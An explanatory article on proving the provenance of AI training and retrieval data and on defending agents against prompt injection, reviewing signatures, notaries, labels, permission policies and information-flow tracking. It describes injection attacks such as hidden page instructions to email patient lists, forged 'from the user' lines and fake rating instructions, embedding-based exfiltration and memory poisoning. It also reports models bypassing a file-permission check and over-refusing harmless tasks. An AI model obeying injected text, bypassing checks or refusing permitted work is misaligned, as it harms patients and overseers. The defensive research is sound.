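A registry could help the developer find the journal's claim. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports on an EU study of an opt-out registry that would recognise works even after people share, reformat or rename them. Its operator would have to check who is entitled to register a work; otherwise, the blogger could register the article too.

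Developers can catch some of these cases with the deduplication software they already use, which finds near-identical pages and usually keeps one. If it keeps the blog's copy, the developer may discard the journal's refusal along with the journal's page. The developer should therefore compare the permissions of all the copies before deleting any. Keller and Thomson suggest that when statements conflict, one refusal should outweigh any number of permissions. Applying that rule to the whole group of copies would keep the article out.

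Under the same rule, a stranger can copy the medicines agency's guideline, attach a refusal and have the genuine guideline removed from the training set. A developer that already knows the agency issues the guideline can ignore the stranger. The developer doesn't know who issued the article, and leaving out one article does less harm than using it without permission.

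## Proof of source for pages, documents and tool results

A developer who finds an article on a blog would like evidence of where it first appeared. Such evidence is scarce, because even someone who downloads a page directly from its publisher usually can't prove it to anyone else. Suppose a company sells the hospital a collection of prescribing documents and says it downloaded the dosage guideline from the medicines agency's website last week. The company knows where the guideline came from because its software checked the site's certificate, but unless the agency signed the guideline, the hospital has to trust the company's claim.

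### Why an encrypted connection leaves no proof

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. At the start of a connection, the server signs some data with its private key, and the two sides agree on secret session keys. The server does not sign the page itself, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. It sends each piece of data *m* with a short tag, computed from *m* and a session key *k*:

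$$
t = \text{MAC}(k, m)
$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code. The company's software recomputes the tag and compares. Only the company and the server know *k*, and the company knows that it didn't write *m*, so *m* must have come from the server.

The hospital can't reason this way, because the company could have written *m* itself. The company could change 10 mg to 100 mg in a recording of the connection and compute a correct tag for the false page. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) identifies these shared keys as the reason TLS data cannot be exported with proof of its origin. The server's signature from the start of the connection shows that somebody connected to the agency, but not what the agency sent.

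### Publishers that sign their responses

The agency could solve this by signing what it sends. HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that Web Bot Auth uses to sign crawler requests, also works for responses. The server puts a digest of the page in a header and signs that header and other parts of the exchange, such as the date and the requested address. The company stores the response, and the hospital checks it with the agency's public key. Guan (2026) notes in *AEX* that the signature stays valid only if the signed parts are unchanged. A delivery service that rewrites the page on its way to the reader would therefore break the signature.

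Signed exchanges bundle a page with its address and headers in one signed package. The format was designed to let other companies' servers deliver a publisher's pages. The signature is valid for at most seven days, so an archive would also need a trusted timestamp. A third proposal, TLS-N, extends TLS so that the server signs the session.

All three need the publisher to change its server. Zhang and colleagues object that this also lets the publisher decide what its users can prove, which is a problem for a customer trying to show that a shop overcharged them. It is less of a problem when the publisher is a medicines agency, which wants people to quote it correctly. If the agency already signs its PDFs, a signed response mainly adds the address and date, which could show, for example, that the agency's website was still offering edition 3 on 5 October.

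### A witness who cannot read the page

When the publisher signs nothing, the company can bring in a witness. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, describe an open-source protocol that needs neither changes to the server nor the publisher's permission. It prevents forgery by not letting the company hold a complete session key during the connection:

1. The company and a notary jointly play the browser's part in setting up the connection. They use multi-party computation, a way of calculating with secrets that neither side reveals, and each ends up with only a share of the keys.
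2. The company requests the page with the notary's help. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. The company commits to the data it received, and the notary signs the commitment.
4. The company shows the hospital all or part of the page. The hospital checks it against the notary's signature and the server's identity.

DECO also splits the keys, but the party that wants the proof can take part directly, without a separate notary. The company can prove a statement about the data while keeping the data secret. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a student uses university records to prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. To convince an auditor later, however, the hospital has to sign a statement about what it witnessed, and the auditor has to trust the hospital.

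If a notary and a company collude, they can combine their shares and forge any page, so the hospital shouldn't accept a notary that the seller runs. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests using independent public notaries, dividing the role among several organisations, or running the notary on secure hardware.

Showing only part of a page creates another opportunity to cheat. If the guideline lists 10 mg for one drug and 100 mg for another, the company could reveal the genuine words "maximum daily dose: 100 mg" and claim they refer to the first drug. DECO therefore requires proof that the extract comes from the right place in the page's structure.

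The time required depends mainly on the amount of data and the distance between the parties. In DECO's tests between data centres in Ohio and Oregon, setting up the connection and sending a query took 5.4 seconds, not counting some earlier preparation. Proving statements about the data took another 4 to 13 seconds. These figures date from 2019 and apply to an older version of TLS.

Grigor and colleagues timed TLSNotary on calls to commercial language models, with 500-byte requests and 1-kilobyte answers. A call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly and 2.46 seconds with a notary. The notarized call took 6.61 seconds by the 32nd message of a conversation, because each request repeats all the earlier messages. The researchers describe the overhead as typically under three times the direct call, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The public notary accepted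 only 16 kilobytes of downloaded data per session, and the researchers' own notaries accepted 64. Many guideline PDFs are far larger, so the method currently suits a single price or dose better than a document collection.

It is faster to have the witness relay the traffic. In TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the witness forwards encrypted packets it can't read, then checks a zero-knowledge proof that they belong to a genuine TLS session. The company holds the complete session key in this mode, so it could forge the agency's answer if it could insert packets between the witness and the agency's server. Another kind of relay runs inside secure hardware, reads the page and signs a statement about it.

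| Method | Must the publisher cooperate? | Whom the hospital trusts besides the publisher | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | Yes | The CA that certified the publisher's key | No comparable test |
| TLSNotary with split keys | No | The notary, not to collude with the company | 16% to 77% longer for a first message, 1.9 to 7.9 times as long by the 32nd |
| DECO | No | Nobody if it takes part itself, otherwise the verifier | 5.4 seconds, plus 4 to 13 for proofs |
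| Relay of encrypted traffic | No | The relay and its network path to the publisher | Less bandwidth than split keys |
| Relay in secure hardware | No | The chip maker and the hardware's defences | Up to about 20% longer |

According to *πCreds* (2026), several systems of this kind are already in production. TLSNotary had not reached version 1.0 in May 2026. The development team's roadmap (PSE, *TLSNotary*) listed full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused, so TLSNotary may not work with sites that accept only TLS 1.3.

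Even a perfect proof shows only what the agency's server sent in one connection. An intruder may have altered the website, and the company may have made several connections and kept the result it preferred. The company could also save a proof of edition 3 and sell it after edition 4 appears, so the hospital should set a maximum age for the proofs it accepts.

### From the PDF to the retrieval index

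Suppose the hospital now has a PDF of the guideline with the agency's valid signature. Before the assistant can search it, indexing software extracts the text, splits it into passages and uses an embedding model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning (3,072 numbers for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large). When a doctor asks a question, the software embeds the question too and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are most similar. As with a PDF's Content Credentials, the agency's signature doesn't carry over to the extracted passages or their embeddings.

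The easiest remedy is for the hospital to keep a source record for each passage, containing the PDF's digest, the passage's position, the version of the extraction software and the date the hospital checked the signature. An auditor can repeat the extraction and compare the results if the hospital has kept the PDF and the software. An auditor who doesn't repeat the extraction has to trust the hospital's record, even if the hospital has signed it.

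The agency could instead sign the passages by combining their hashes in a Merkle tree and signing the root. With 64 passages, each needs a proof of six hashes, or 192 bytes, which can accompany it to the model's input. However, each passage is separated from its context. The passage after the one that gives 10 mg may halve the dose for patients with kidney disease, and a valid proof for the first doesn't show that the second exists. The agency can reduce this risk by repeating the drug, patient group and edition in every passage. The hospital also has to keep the passages as the agency divided them, because trimming or merging them changes their hashes.

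A summary is a new text, so the agency's signature can't cover it. The summarising service can sign a record that links the guideline's digest to the summary's, but the record doesn't show whether the summary left out the kidney warning.

Embeddings need separate protection, because someone with access to the database can change the numbers without changing the text. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) shows how an insider could smuggle out confidential data by hiding it in small changes to the embeddings that don't affect search results. Two standard anomaly detectors did no better than chance against one such technique, a slight rotation of the embeddings, on all five embedding models tested. Wanger surveyed seven vector databases and search libraries and found none with a built-in integrity check for embeddings.

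Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs a record containing the name of the embedding model and digests of the passage and its embedding. A checker that verifies the signature and recomputes the digests can then distinguish an altered embedding from altered text or a different model. An embedding stored only in a lossy compressed form can't pass, because the original bytes are gone.

VectorPin detects any change made after signing but, like any signature, it can't detect a false dose that was already in the text. The record also doesn't include its place in the database unless the hospital adds an identifier. Without one, somebody could copy a withdrawn passage, along with its embedding and valid signature, from an old collection into the current one.

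### PARSE and real documents

In software, "provenance" sometimes means a record of how a document was processed, with no check on who issued it. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes a program that rewrites retrieved documents to remove planted instructions before an AI agent reads them. A language model first estimates how strongly the document directs its reader. The program gives documents that score below 0.5 a simple paraphrase. For the rest, the model scores each sentence for signs of an injection and lists the document's facts. A second model rewrites the suspicious sentences, and a final check confirms that the new version contains every listed fact. The "provenance trace" that PARSE returns consists of the sentence scores, their labels and the facts.

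Pai tested it on 122 tasks built from real financial filings, US federal regulations, medical abstracts, scientific abstracts and reports of software failures. Each document was at most 500 words long. A language model wrote the tasks and the planted instructions, which imitated the professional style of the document, and no human checked them. The test compared eight conditions, including two simplified versions of PARSE that both did worse than the full one. These are the other six:

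| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Marking the retrieved text with delimiters | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Repeating the agent's instructions after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing everything | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety filter | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE reduced successful attacks from 31 to 19. The *p*-value was 0.014, above the threshold of 0.0071 that Pai set to allow for seven comparisons, so the improvement may be due to chance. Only Llama Guard met the threshold, and it blocked too much legitimate work to be useful. PARSE also sent 59% of the documents to the simple paraphrase, a method that showed no clear benefit in the same test.

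The attackers in this test didn't know how PARSE works. Pai warns that an attacker who did could phrase an instruction as a fact, which PARSE is designed to preserve. The same design makes PARSE unsuitable for catching forged guidelines. A forged line such as "The maximum daily dose is 100 mg" looks like an ordinary medical fact, so PARSE would probably keep it. Rewriting a genuine guideline also breaks its link to the agency's signature, so the hospital should check the signature first and keep the original. Neither the signature nor PARSE's scores can determine whether the assistant should follow instructions in a passage.

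### Signed tool definitions

The hospital's assistant might also look up doses with a tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool has a definition that gives its name, description and input format. The model uses this definition to decide whether and how to call the tool, so someone who alters the definition can change what the agent does.

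Wanger also works on SchemaPin, which lets developers sign the definitions of their tools' inputs. The agent's software checks the signature before calling a tool, and blocks the call if the definition has changed since the developer signed it.

Suppose a tool called "get_max_dose" has a signed definition *D*, which states that the tool returns the maximum daily dose of any drug from the agency's current guideline. The assistant calls the tool, which returns *r*, "100 mg". In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the hospital knows that *K* says *D*, where *K* is the developer's key. It can't conclude that *K* says *r*, because the developer signed *D* months before the tool produced *r*. The signature on *D* would remain valid even if an intruder had changed the tool's database or the developer had never updated it.

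The tool's server could sign each result together with the question and the date. The signature would show which server returned "100 mg", but the number could still come from a withdrawn guideline. It would be better for the tool to return the agency's signed passage with its Merkle proof, so that the hospital can check the dose without trusting the tool's developer.

### Signed records of model calls

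The assistant often runs on another company's model, which the hospital reaches through an API (an interface for other programs), sometimes via a reseller. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models. In that audit, 45.83% of the endpoints failed a test of the model's identity.

In AEX, Guan's proposed extension to these APIs, the provider hashes the request and the answer, signs the two hashes together and returns this signed record with the answer. The hospital recomputes both hashes and compares them with those in the record. If a reseller is allowed to rewrite requests, the reseller signs a receipt linking the hash of the old request to the hash of the new one, so its changes don't look like tampering.

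Models often send their answers in pieces, and a signature on each piece would not reveal that one was missing. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

$$
c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i)
$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is the hash of piece *i* and its position, and *c*<sub>0</sub> depends on the request. The provider signs the last value. Removing, adding or reordering pieces changes it.

In 100 runs on one computer with a simulated model, the median time to check a record was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. That is far less time than a notary adds, but the provider has to adopt AEX, while TLSNotary requires nothing from the provider. The tests are also weak evidence of how AEX would perform on a real network.

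The record would help the hospital investigate a wrong dose. The request contains the passages the assistant retrieved, so if the hospital kept a copy and had AEX cover the whole request, it could prove whether "100 mg" was already in the text it sent or first appeared in the model's answer. The record doesn't prove which model ran, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that the answer is true.

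## Deciding which text may instruct a model

A hospital can have good proof that a page came from the medicines agency's website and still have its patient list stolen through instructions on that page. Suppose an intruder has added a line telling AI assistants to email the list to an outside address. The hospital's software checks the page's origin, then passes the text to the language model, which takes no part in the check and may follow the added instruction.

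Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, trace the weakness to attention, the calculation that determines how much each token in a model draws on the tokens before it. The score for token *i* drawing on token *j* is

$$
a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}
$$

where *q*<sub>i</sub> and *k*<sub>j</sub> are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes from the two tokens and their context. Nothing in the formula records who supplied either token. A model can guess from the wording that a passage is a document and not a request, but an attacker chooses the wording. Adding the page's signature to the prompt wouldn't help, because a language model predicts text and can't be relied on to do the arithmetic of checking a signature.

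### Labels and forged labels

A simple precaution is to label each text with its source and add a warning if the source is untrusted, but these labels are also just text. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tests how well they work and what happens when an attacker adds a false one.

The attacker in the experiment was an AI agent connected to its target through A2A, a protocol that lets agents send each other tasks. It asked the target to install and call a tool that would send a decoy secret file back to the attacker. The targets were three agent programs, each tested with five Chinese language models. In half the runs, the target's software added a weak label stating only that the message had arrived over A2A. In the other half, it added a strong label that gave the sender's name, marked the message as untrusted and included an instruction not to follow instructions in it, and the system prompt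 (the developer's standing instructions) repeated this warning. In half the runs with each label, the attacker began its message with a forged line claiming that it came directly from the user. Han ran every combination 20 times, or 1,200 runs in all, and counted a breach whenever the model failed to refuse fully, even if other software then stopped the attack.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
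|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

The forged line raised the average breach rate under the strong label from 25% to 42% across the three programs. Most of the increase came from Claude Code, and the small fall for OpenClaw could easily be due to chance. With the strong label and no forgery, two models were never breached, while Kimi K2.7 Code was breached in 62% of runs, rising to 95% with the forged line.

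The unlabelled runs took place on different days from the others. When Han compared no label with the weak label on a single day, the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant, so the exact benefit of a label is uncertain. The attacker also never adapted its message to the defence, as a determined attacker would.

In the forged runs, the target's software correctly labelled the message as coming from another agent. The model received both this label and the forged line, and often acted on the forged line. Han argues that the forgery would not arise if the recipient could verify the source, but did not test signed messages. If the software verifies the signature and then gives the model the whole message, the forged line is still in the text. The software also has to remove the line, refuse the message or restrict what the model can do after reading it.

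Strong labels can also interfere with legitimate tasks. In a separate test, an agent asked Claude Code to register a harmless calculator tool. With the strong label, GLM-5.3 went from completing all 20 requests to refusing all 20. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because it gave up when the program's file-permission check stopped it. MiniMax-M3 completed every request, in several cases by using the command line to bypass the same check. OpenClaw completed all its tasks with or without the label, though one kind took 13 to 19 seconds longer.

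### Telling the model what to obey

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a retrieved page or tool result. The model is trained on examples with conflicting instructions and learns to follow the one from the higher-ranking source. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires retraining the model on a large amount of purpose-made data. A hospital that rents another company's model can't do this itself. The ranking also remains a learned tendency, which the right wording may overcome.

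Neelou and colleagues propose a framework that works with existing models. It wraps user messages and tool results in separate tags, adds a short hash to each tag so that software can reject altered prompts, and puts written warnings in the prompt. They report no measurements and concede that models may interpret the warnings differently and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them.

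Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, replaces the hash with a signature:

1. The application divides the prompt into segments and rates each as trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It also records whether the segment contains instructions, content or data.
2. It hashes the segment together with these details and signs the hash.
3. A gateway in front of the model checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails.
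4. The model receives the segments with an instruction to obey only the trusted ones.

An attacker who types a fake "trusted" segment into a document can't sign it, so the gateway will detect it. Peh tried this once, and the gateway rejected the prompt. In the main experiment, which didn't test forged segments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews, some of which ended with a fake system instruction to give a rating of 100. The attack succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts on ordinary prompts and in none of 300 on fenced prompts.

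The signatures can't explain that difference, since neither model checked them. The fenced prompts also came with emphatic instructions never to obey untrusted text, and Peh did not test the same instructions with unsigned tags. The result could therefore be due entirely to the tags and instructions. All 300 attempts were also of one kind. Even if they had been independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would fail in all of them with a probability of

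$$
0.99^{300} \approx 0.05
$$

Peh, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, presents the result as a proof of concept. The system added only 2.24 milliseconds per request, but the paper doesn't report whether the models still rated honest reviews correctly.

The application may rate a segment wrongly before signing it. The signature also doesn't identify the prompt the segment belongs to, so it would still be valid if an attacker copied a genuine trusted segment into another prompt. The gateway would need another check to prevent this, such as a limit on the segment's age.

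### Source marks inside the model

Zhang and colleagues change the model so that sources affect attention directly. The application gives every token a number, called a ring: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text. The attention score becomes

$$
a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}
$$

where *B* is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. At the start of the security training, *B* is strongly negative where the model's or user's tokens would draw on untrusted ones, and zero elsewhere. Training then adjusts it. If the entry were −10, for example, an untrusted token's weight relative to the others would shrink by a factor of *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. A forged line claiming to come from the user would still be in ring 3, because the ring comes from the application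 and not from the text.

The researchers adapted four small open models, first with 105,000 general examples to preserve their ordinary abilities and then with 60,200 security examples. They also gave each model the security training without the rings, to see what the rings added. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Original model | Trained without rings | Trained with rings |
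|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, optimised against the model | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, optimised against the model | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Against familiar attacks, the rings added almost no protection beyond ordinary training. They helped more against unfamiliar attacks and most against NeuExe, which searches for text that triggers a particular model. When the researchers set *B* to zero in the finished model, 72% of the SEP attacks succeeded, so most of the protection comes from the attention table. The researchers tested their own method, and the DataSentinel set has only 178 examples.

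To measure how the change affected answer quality, Zhang and colleagues had another language model compare answers from the changed and original models to 805 general requests. The changed Llama scored 48.8% and the changed Mistral 7B scored 42.7%, where 50% means equal quality. These requests don't test whether a model can still use a retrieved document, which is the design's biggest problem. In the security training examples, only the planted instruction was in ring 3, and the document around it was in ring 2. But a real web page arrives in one piece, and the hospital doesn't know which line is hostile. If it puts the agency's whole page in ring 3, the model will largely ignore the dose along with the attack. If it puts the page in ring 2, *B* does nothing to suppress the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model also suppresses legitimate text in ring 3, and they suggest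 more rings or an additional detector.

### Signed prompts with shrinking permissions

The hospital can instead assume that some attack will persuade the model, and limit the damage. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, treat an agent's work as a family tree of prompts. The user's request is the root, and every step the agent derives from it, such as "search for the current dose", is a child of an earlier prompt. Each prompt has the form

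$$
P = (\text{text},\ \text{id},\ \text{parent},\ \text{policy},\ \sigma)
$$

where σ is the agent's signature over the other fields. A child also carries its parent's text and signature and those of the root, so the record stays the same size however long the chain becomes. The policy lists allowed and denied resources, along with limits such as "read only". A child's lists follow from those of its parent, the tool it uses and the organisation:

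$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{child}} &= A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}}\\
D_{\text{child}} &= D_{\text{parent}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}
\end{aligned}
$$

An action must be in the allowed list *A* and absent from the denied list *D*. *A* is the intersection of the policies' allowed lists, so a child can't have permissions its parent lacks. *D* is the union of their denied lists, so a denial at the root applies to every descendant. Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the caller's signature, combines the policies again and refuses anything they don't permit.

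Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to look up a maximum dose online and email a summary of one patient's medication to a colleague, Dr Osei. The page it finds has a hidden instruction to send out patient records, and the model obeys. Call the summary to Dr Osei *s*, the patient's full record to some other employee *r*, and the whole patient list to an outside address *p*. The email tool can send all three. The hospital allows *s* and *r* and denies *p*. If the doctor's request carries permission only for *s*,

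$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{child}} &= \{s\} \cap \{s, r, p\} \cap \{s, r\} = \{s\}\\
D_{\text{child}} &= \varnothing \cup \varnothing \cup \{p\} = \{p\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The summary goes out, and the software blocks the other two emails. It can block them without recognising the hidden instruction as an attack, so rewording the instruction makes no difference.

The protection depends heavily on the root policy, which Rajagopalan and Rao build from the user's role and credentials, the organisation's rules and any restrictions the user states. A busy doctor will probably state none. If the doctor's role permits all three emails, the first line becomes {*s*, *r*, *p*} ∩ {*s*, *r*, *p*} ∩ {*s*, *r*} = {*s*, *r*}, and the page can make the assistant send the full record to an employee working with the attacker. Even the narrow policy doesn't protect the contents of the permitted email, so the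 page can still make the assistant write 100 mg in the summary for Dr Osei.

The signature doesn't detect the attack either. The model receives the hidden instruction as ordinary page text and turns it into a new prompt, which the agent's software signs like any other. Signatures do stop an outsider from inserting a prompt or widening a policy on the way to the tool. They are weaker against a dishonest agent with its own key, because the published checking procedure verifies the agent's signature but never compares the child's policy with the parent's. The hospital would have to add that comparison.

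A hash chain like the one in AEX similarly protects the agent's memory by revealing any later change to the memory's history. But if a hostile page arrived as a genuine tool result, the chain preserves it as a correct entry.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that in their own tests they detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They give one representative attack per category but don't name a benchmark, state the number of attacks, or measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which stands to gain from a good result because the system runs on a platform called MACAW.

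The paper's example also shows how easily a policy can have a gap. An agent searches for login files, lists a folder and then tries to read "cred.txt". According to the paper, the denied pattern `*credential*` blocks the last step. Under ordinary wildcard rules it wouldn't, because "cred.txt" doesn't contain the word "credential". Only an allowed list that left the file out would stop the agent. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation. For attacks that use innocent-sounding paraphrases, they rely partly on a language model that scores how far a step has drifted from the original request, and the mathematical guarantees don't cover that score.

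### Following data outside the model

Permission lists allow or block an action regardless of what led the model to take it. Information-flow tracking also tracks where the data came from, so software can allow an email to an address the doctor typed but refuse one to an address from a web page.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

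1. A privileged model reads the doctor's request, but no untrusted data, and writes the steps as a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads the web page and extracts values such as the dose. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the hospital's policy.

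If trusted data has the label 1 and untrusted data has the label 0, a value computed from *x* and *y* gets the lower of the two:

$$
\ell\big(f(x, y)\big) = \min\big(\ell(x), \ell(y)\big)
$$

For the doctor's email, the recipient is labelled 1 because Dr Osei's name came from the request, and the dose is labelled 0. A sensible policy requires a 1 for the recipient and accepts a 0 in the body of an internal email. The hidden instruction to send out records never reaches the privileged model, so it can't add a step to the program. But the instruction might still lead the quarantined model to return 100 mg as the dose, and the policy would allow that.

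The interpreter has to label actions by the data that triggered them, as well as labeling values. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to email every ward if the page reports a new limit. All the recipients are trusted, but the page's content determines whether the emails go out, and labels on values alone would miss this.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday tasks, software tools and attacks. With CaMeL's protection on, the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Peh lists the 77% as CaMeL's rate of preventing attacks, but the CaMeL paper reports it only as the task completion rate. Peh also reports that CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many tokens. By design, CaMeL blocks attacks that need a data flow the policy forbids. Neelou and colleagues object that developers have to restructure their applications to use CaMeL,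 which may be impractical. The objection is fair, although they are promoting a rival framework.

FIDES, by researchers at Microsoft, adds labels to a more conventional agent with one main model. Once that model reads untrusted text, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can block it from using sensitive tools. This would severely limit most agents as soon as they read a web page, so FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable that the model can pass along without reading. Its developers also tested it on AgentDojo.

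Tracking outside the model is the strongest of these designs for a hospital assistant that can send records or change prescriptions, because it still works when the model follows instructions it shouldn't. Labels and training are useful additions because they make that happen less often.

### When the source label misleads

All these designs need someone to decide which sources to trust, and an attacker may take over a trusted source. If the hospital has marked the agency's website as trusted and an intruder edits it, a model that has learned to obey trusted text will obey the intruder. The hospital can limit the damage by leaving the agency off its access list for commands. The intruder can then still supply a false dose but can't make the model send out the patient list.

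The agent's own memory may also have been corrupted. In another 320 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave agents the memory of an earlier task similar to the attacker's. The breach rate rose from 40% to 81% when the memory recorded a success, and fell to 6% when it recorded a failure. A memory of success raised the rate even under the strong label. One successful attack may therefore make the next one easier, unless the software labels memories by the source of the events they record.

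A genuine document can also quote a hostile one. Suppose the agency publishes a signed security warning that reproduces the hidden instruction so that hospitals can search for it. In Lampson and colleagues' notation, the agency says that the attacker says *s*, which is different from the agency saying *s*. But software that marks the whole document as trusted marks the quotation as trusted too. Deleting anything that looks like an attack also causes problems. In an example from Neelou and colleagues, an assistant writes a report and omits an email that contains an injection, but a similar omission here would discard the part of the warning the hospital most needs. It's safer to let the model read the whole warning as information without giving any of it authority to start an action.

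The hardest case is a user who wants the assistant to follow a document. A technician might upload a manufacturer's PDF and ask the assistant to carry out its installation steps, which gives the document some of the technician's authority to instruct the assistant. Peh's rule that untrusted text must never count as instructions would forbid this, and a model that barely attends to ring 3 might miss the steps. CaMeL's privileged model can't plan from a document it isn't allowed to read. Permission intersection works better, because the steps can run as children of the technician's request, with no more permission than the request had. But if the technician is entitled to delete a database, it wouldn't stop step 14 from deleting one, even if the technician hadn't noticed that step.

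The assistant can treat the steps as proposals. The quarantined model lists them as data, ordinary software carries out the harmless ones, and the technician must approve any step with serious consequences.

### Signed consent to one action

If the user's approval is just a message in the conversation, an attacker can forge it as easily as Han's attacker forged a line from the user. A signed user mandate is a statement, signed with the user's own key, that authorises a particular action. For the doctor's email, it would work like this:

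1. The assistant proposes the email.
2. Software outside the model shows the doctor the exact recipient and text.
3. If the doctor agrees, the doctor's phone signs the action, the recipient, a digest of the text, an expiry time and a number that is valid only once. The model has no access to the key.
4. The email system checks the signature, compares each detail with the email it is about to send, and records the number as used.

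If a hostile page changes the recipient or adds the patient list, the details no longer match and the email system refuses to send the email. The single-use number prevents the assistant from sending the same email again. In Rajagopalan and Rao's related mechanism, a tool runs only if the agent's history contains a signed record such as "approval granted". But unless that record names the recipient and text, a hijacked assistant could use an approval for one email to send another.

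A mandate can also cover actions that the user hasn't seen yet. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has one kind of mandate for an exact basket of goods at a stated price and another that sets conditions for a purchase while the user is away. The broader kind is more convenient, but an attacker could use hostile text to steer the agent toward any purchase the conditions permit. Similarly, a doctor who signs "send Dr Osei whatever is relevant this week" hasn't approved any specific item to send.

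The doctor may sign a mandate without reading it, even if it is exact, especially if it is the fortieth request that day, so the hospital should reserve mandates for actions that would be hard to undo. A mandate doesn't give the doctor any permission the hospital has withheld, so the email system still has to apply the hospital's rules. If the page supplied the wrong dose, the doctor may read the email carefully and still sign it with the wrong dose, 100 mg.

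## What happens when a source is withdrawn after use

Suppose the medicines agency announces that a dosage guideline circulating under its name is a forgery that gives the maximum daily dose as 100 mg instead of 10 mg. The hospital indexed the file six months ago, its assistant has summarised it, and an AI company has trained a model on it. Refusing the file from now on does not remove its effect on the model, because a training document keeps affecting a model's answers even if nobody opens it again. Refusal is enough for a stolen certificate once the browser has received the revocation, because a certificate affects a browser only when the browser checks it.

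Suppose instead that the guideline is genuine and correct, but the agency licensed it to the company for one year and the year is over. The company has to search for the same things as after a forgery. After a forgery, the problem is the false dose, so the company has to look for it in copies from other suppliers too, warn people who may have acted on it, and keep one copy as evidence. When a licence ends, the problem is that the company is still using the text, even if it never comes up in the model's output. The company can keep a copy that it holds under a separate licence. Whether it may keep a model it trained during the year depends on the licence and the law.

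### Finding everything made from the guideline

The signed processing records described earlier let a hospital trace a model back to its dataset. For a recall, the company follows the same records forwards:

1. It starts with the digest of the withdrawn file.
2. It finds every record that lists this digest as an input, and notes the outputs.
3. It repeats the search with each output until it finds nothing new.

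The files and the steps that connect them form a lineage graph. These are the main things the search should find:

| Item | How to find it | After a forgery | After permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Matching digests, plus a text comparison for edited copies | Remove all of them from use | Delete those held under the ended licence |
| Passages and embeddings | The source record stored with each passage | Delete | Delete |
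| Summaries | A record of the documents behind each summary | Write them again without the guideline | Check whether the licence covers them |
| Synthetic data, such as questions and answers that a model wrote from the guideline | A record of what the model was given | Delete, or check every answer | Check whether the licence covers it |
| Models | Training records | Retrain, correct or withdraw | Check whether the licence lets them stay in use |

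The search stops wherever a record is missing. For example, the company that trained an assistant for pharmacists had no record for its fine-tuning questions and answers. If somebody wrote them with the help of a chatbot that had read the forged guideline, the search would miss them.

### Results that survive the loss of a source

The search also finds results that don't need the guideline because another source supports them. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) showed how a database can identify these results. Each row gets a variable as its label. When a query combines two rows to produce a result, it multiplies their labels. When there are several ways to produce the same result, it adds the labels from each.

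Take the genuine guideline with the ended licence. The hospital's database gives a maximum of 5 mg for patients with kidney disease. It can get this figure by combining the guideline's 10 mg (*a*) with a separate rule that halves the dose for these patients (*b*), or by reading it directly from a drug handbook (*c*). The label is therefore *a*·*b* + *c*. To withdraw the guideline, the database sets *a* to 0:

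$$
0 \cdot b + c = c
$$

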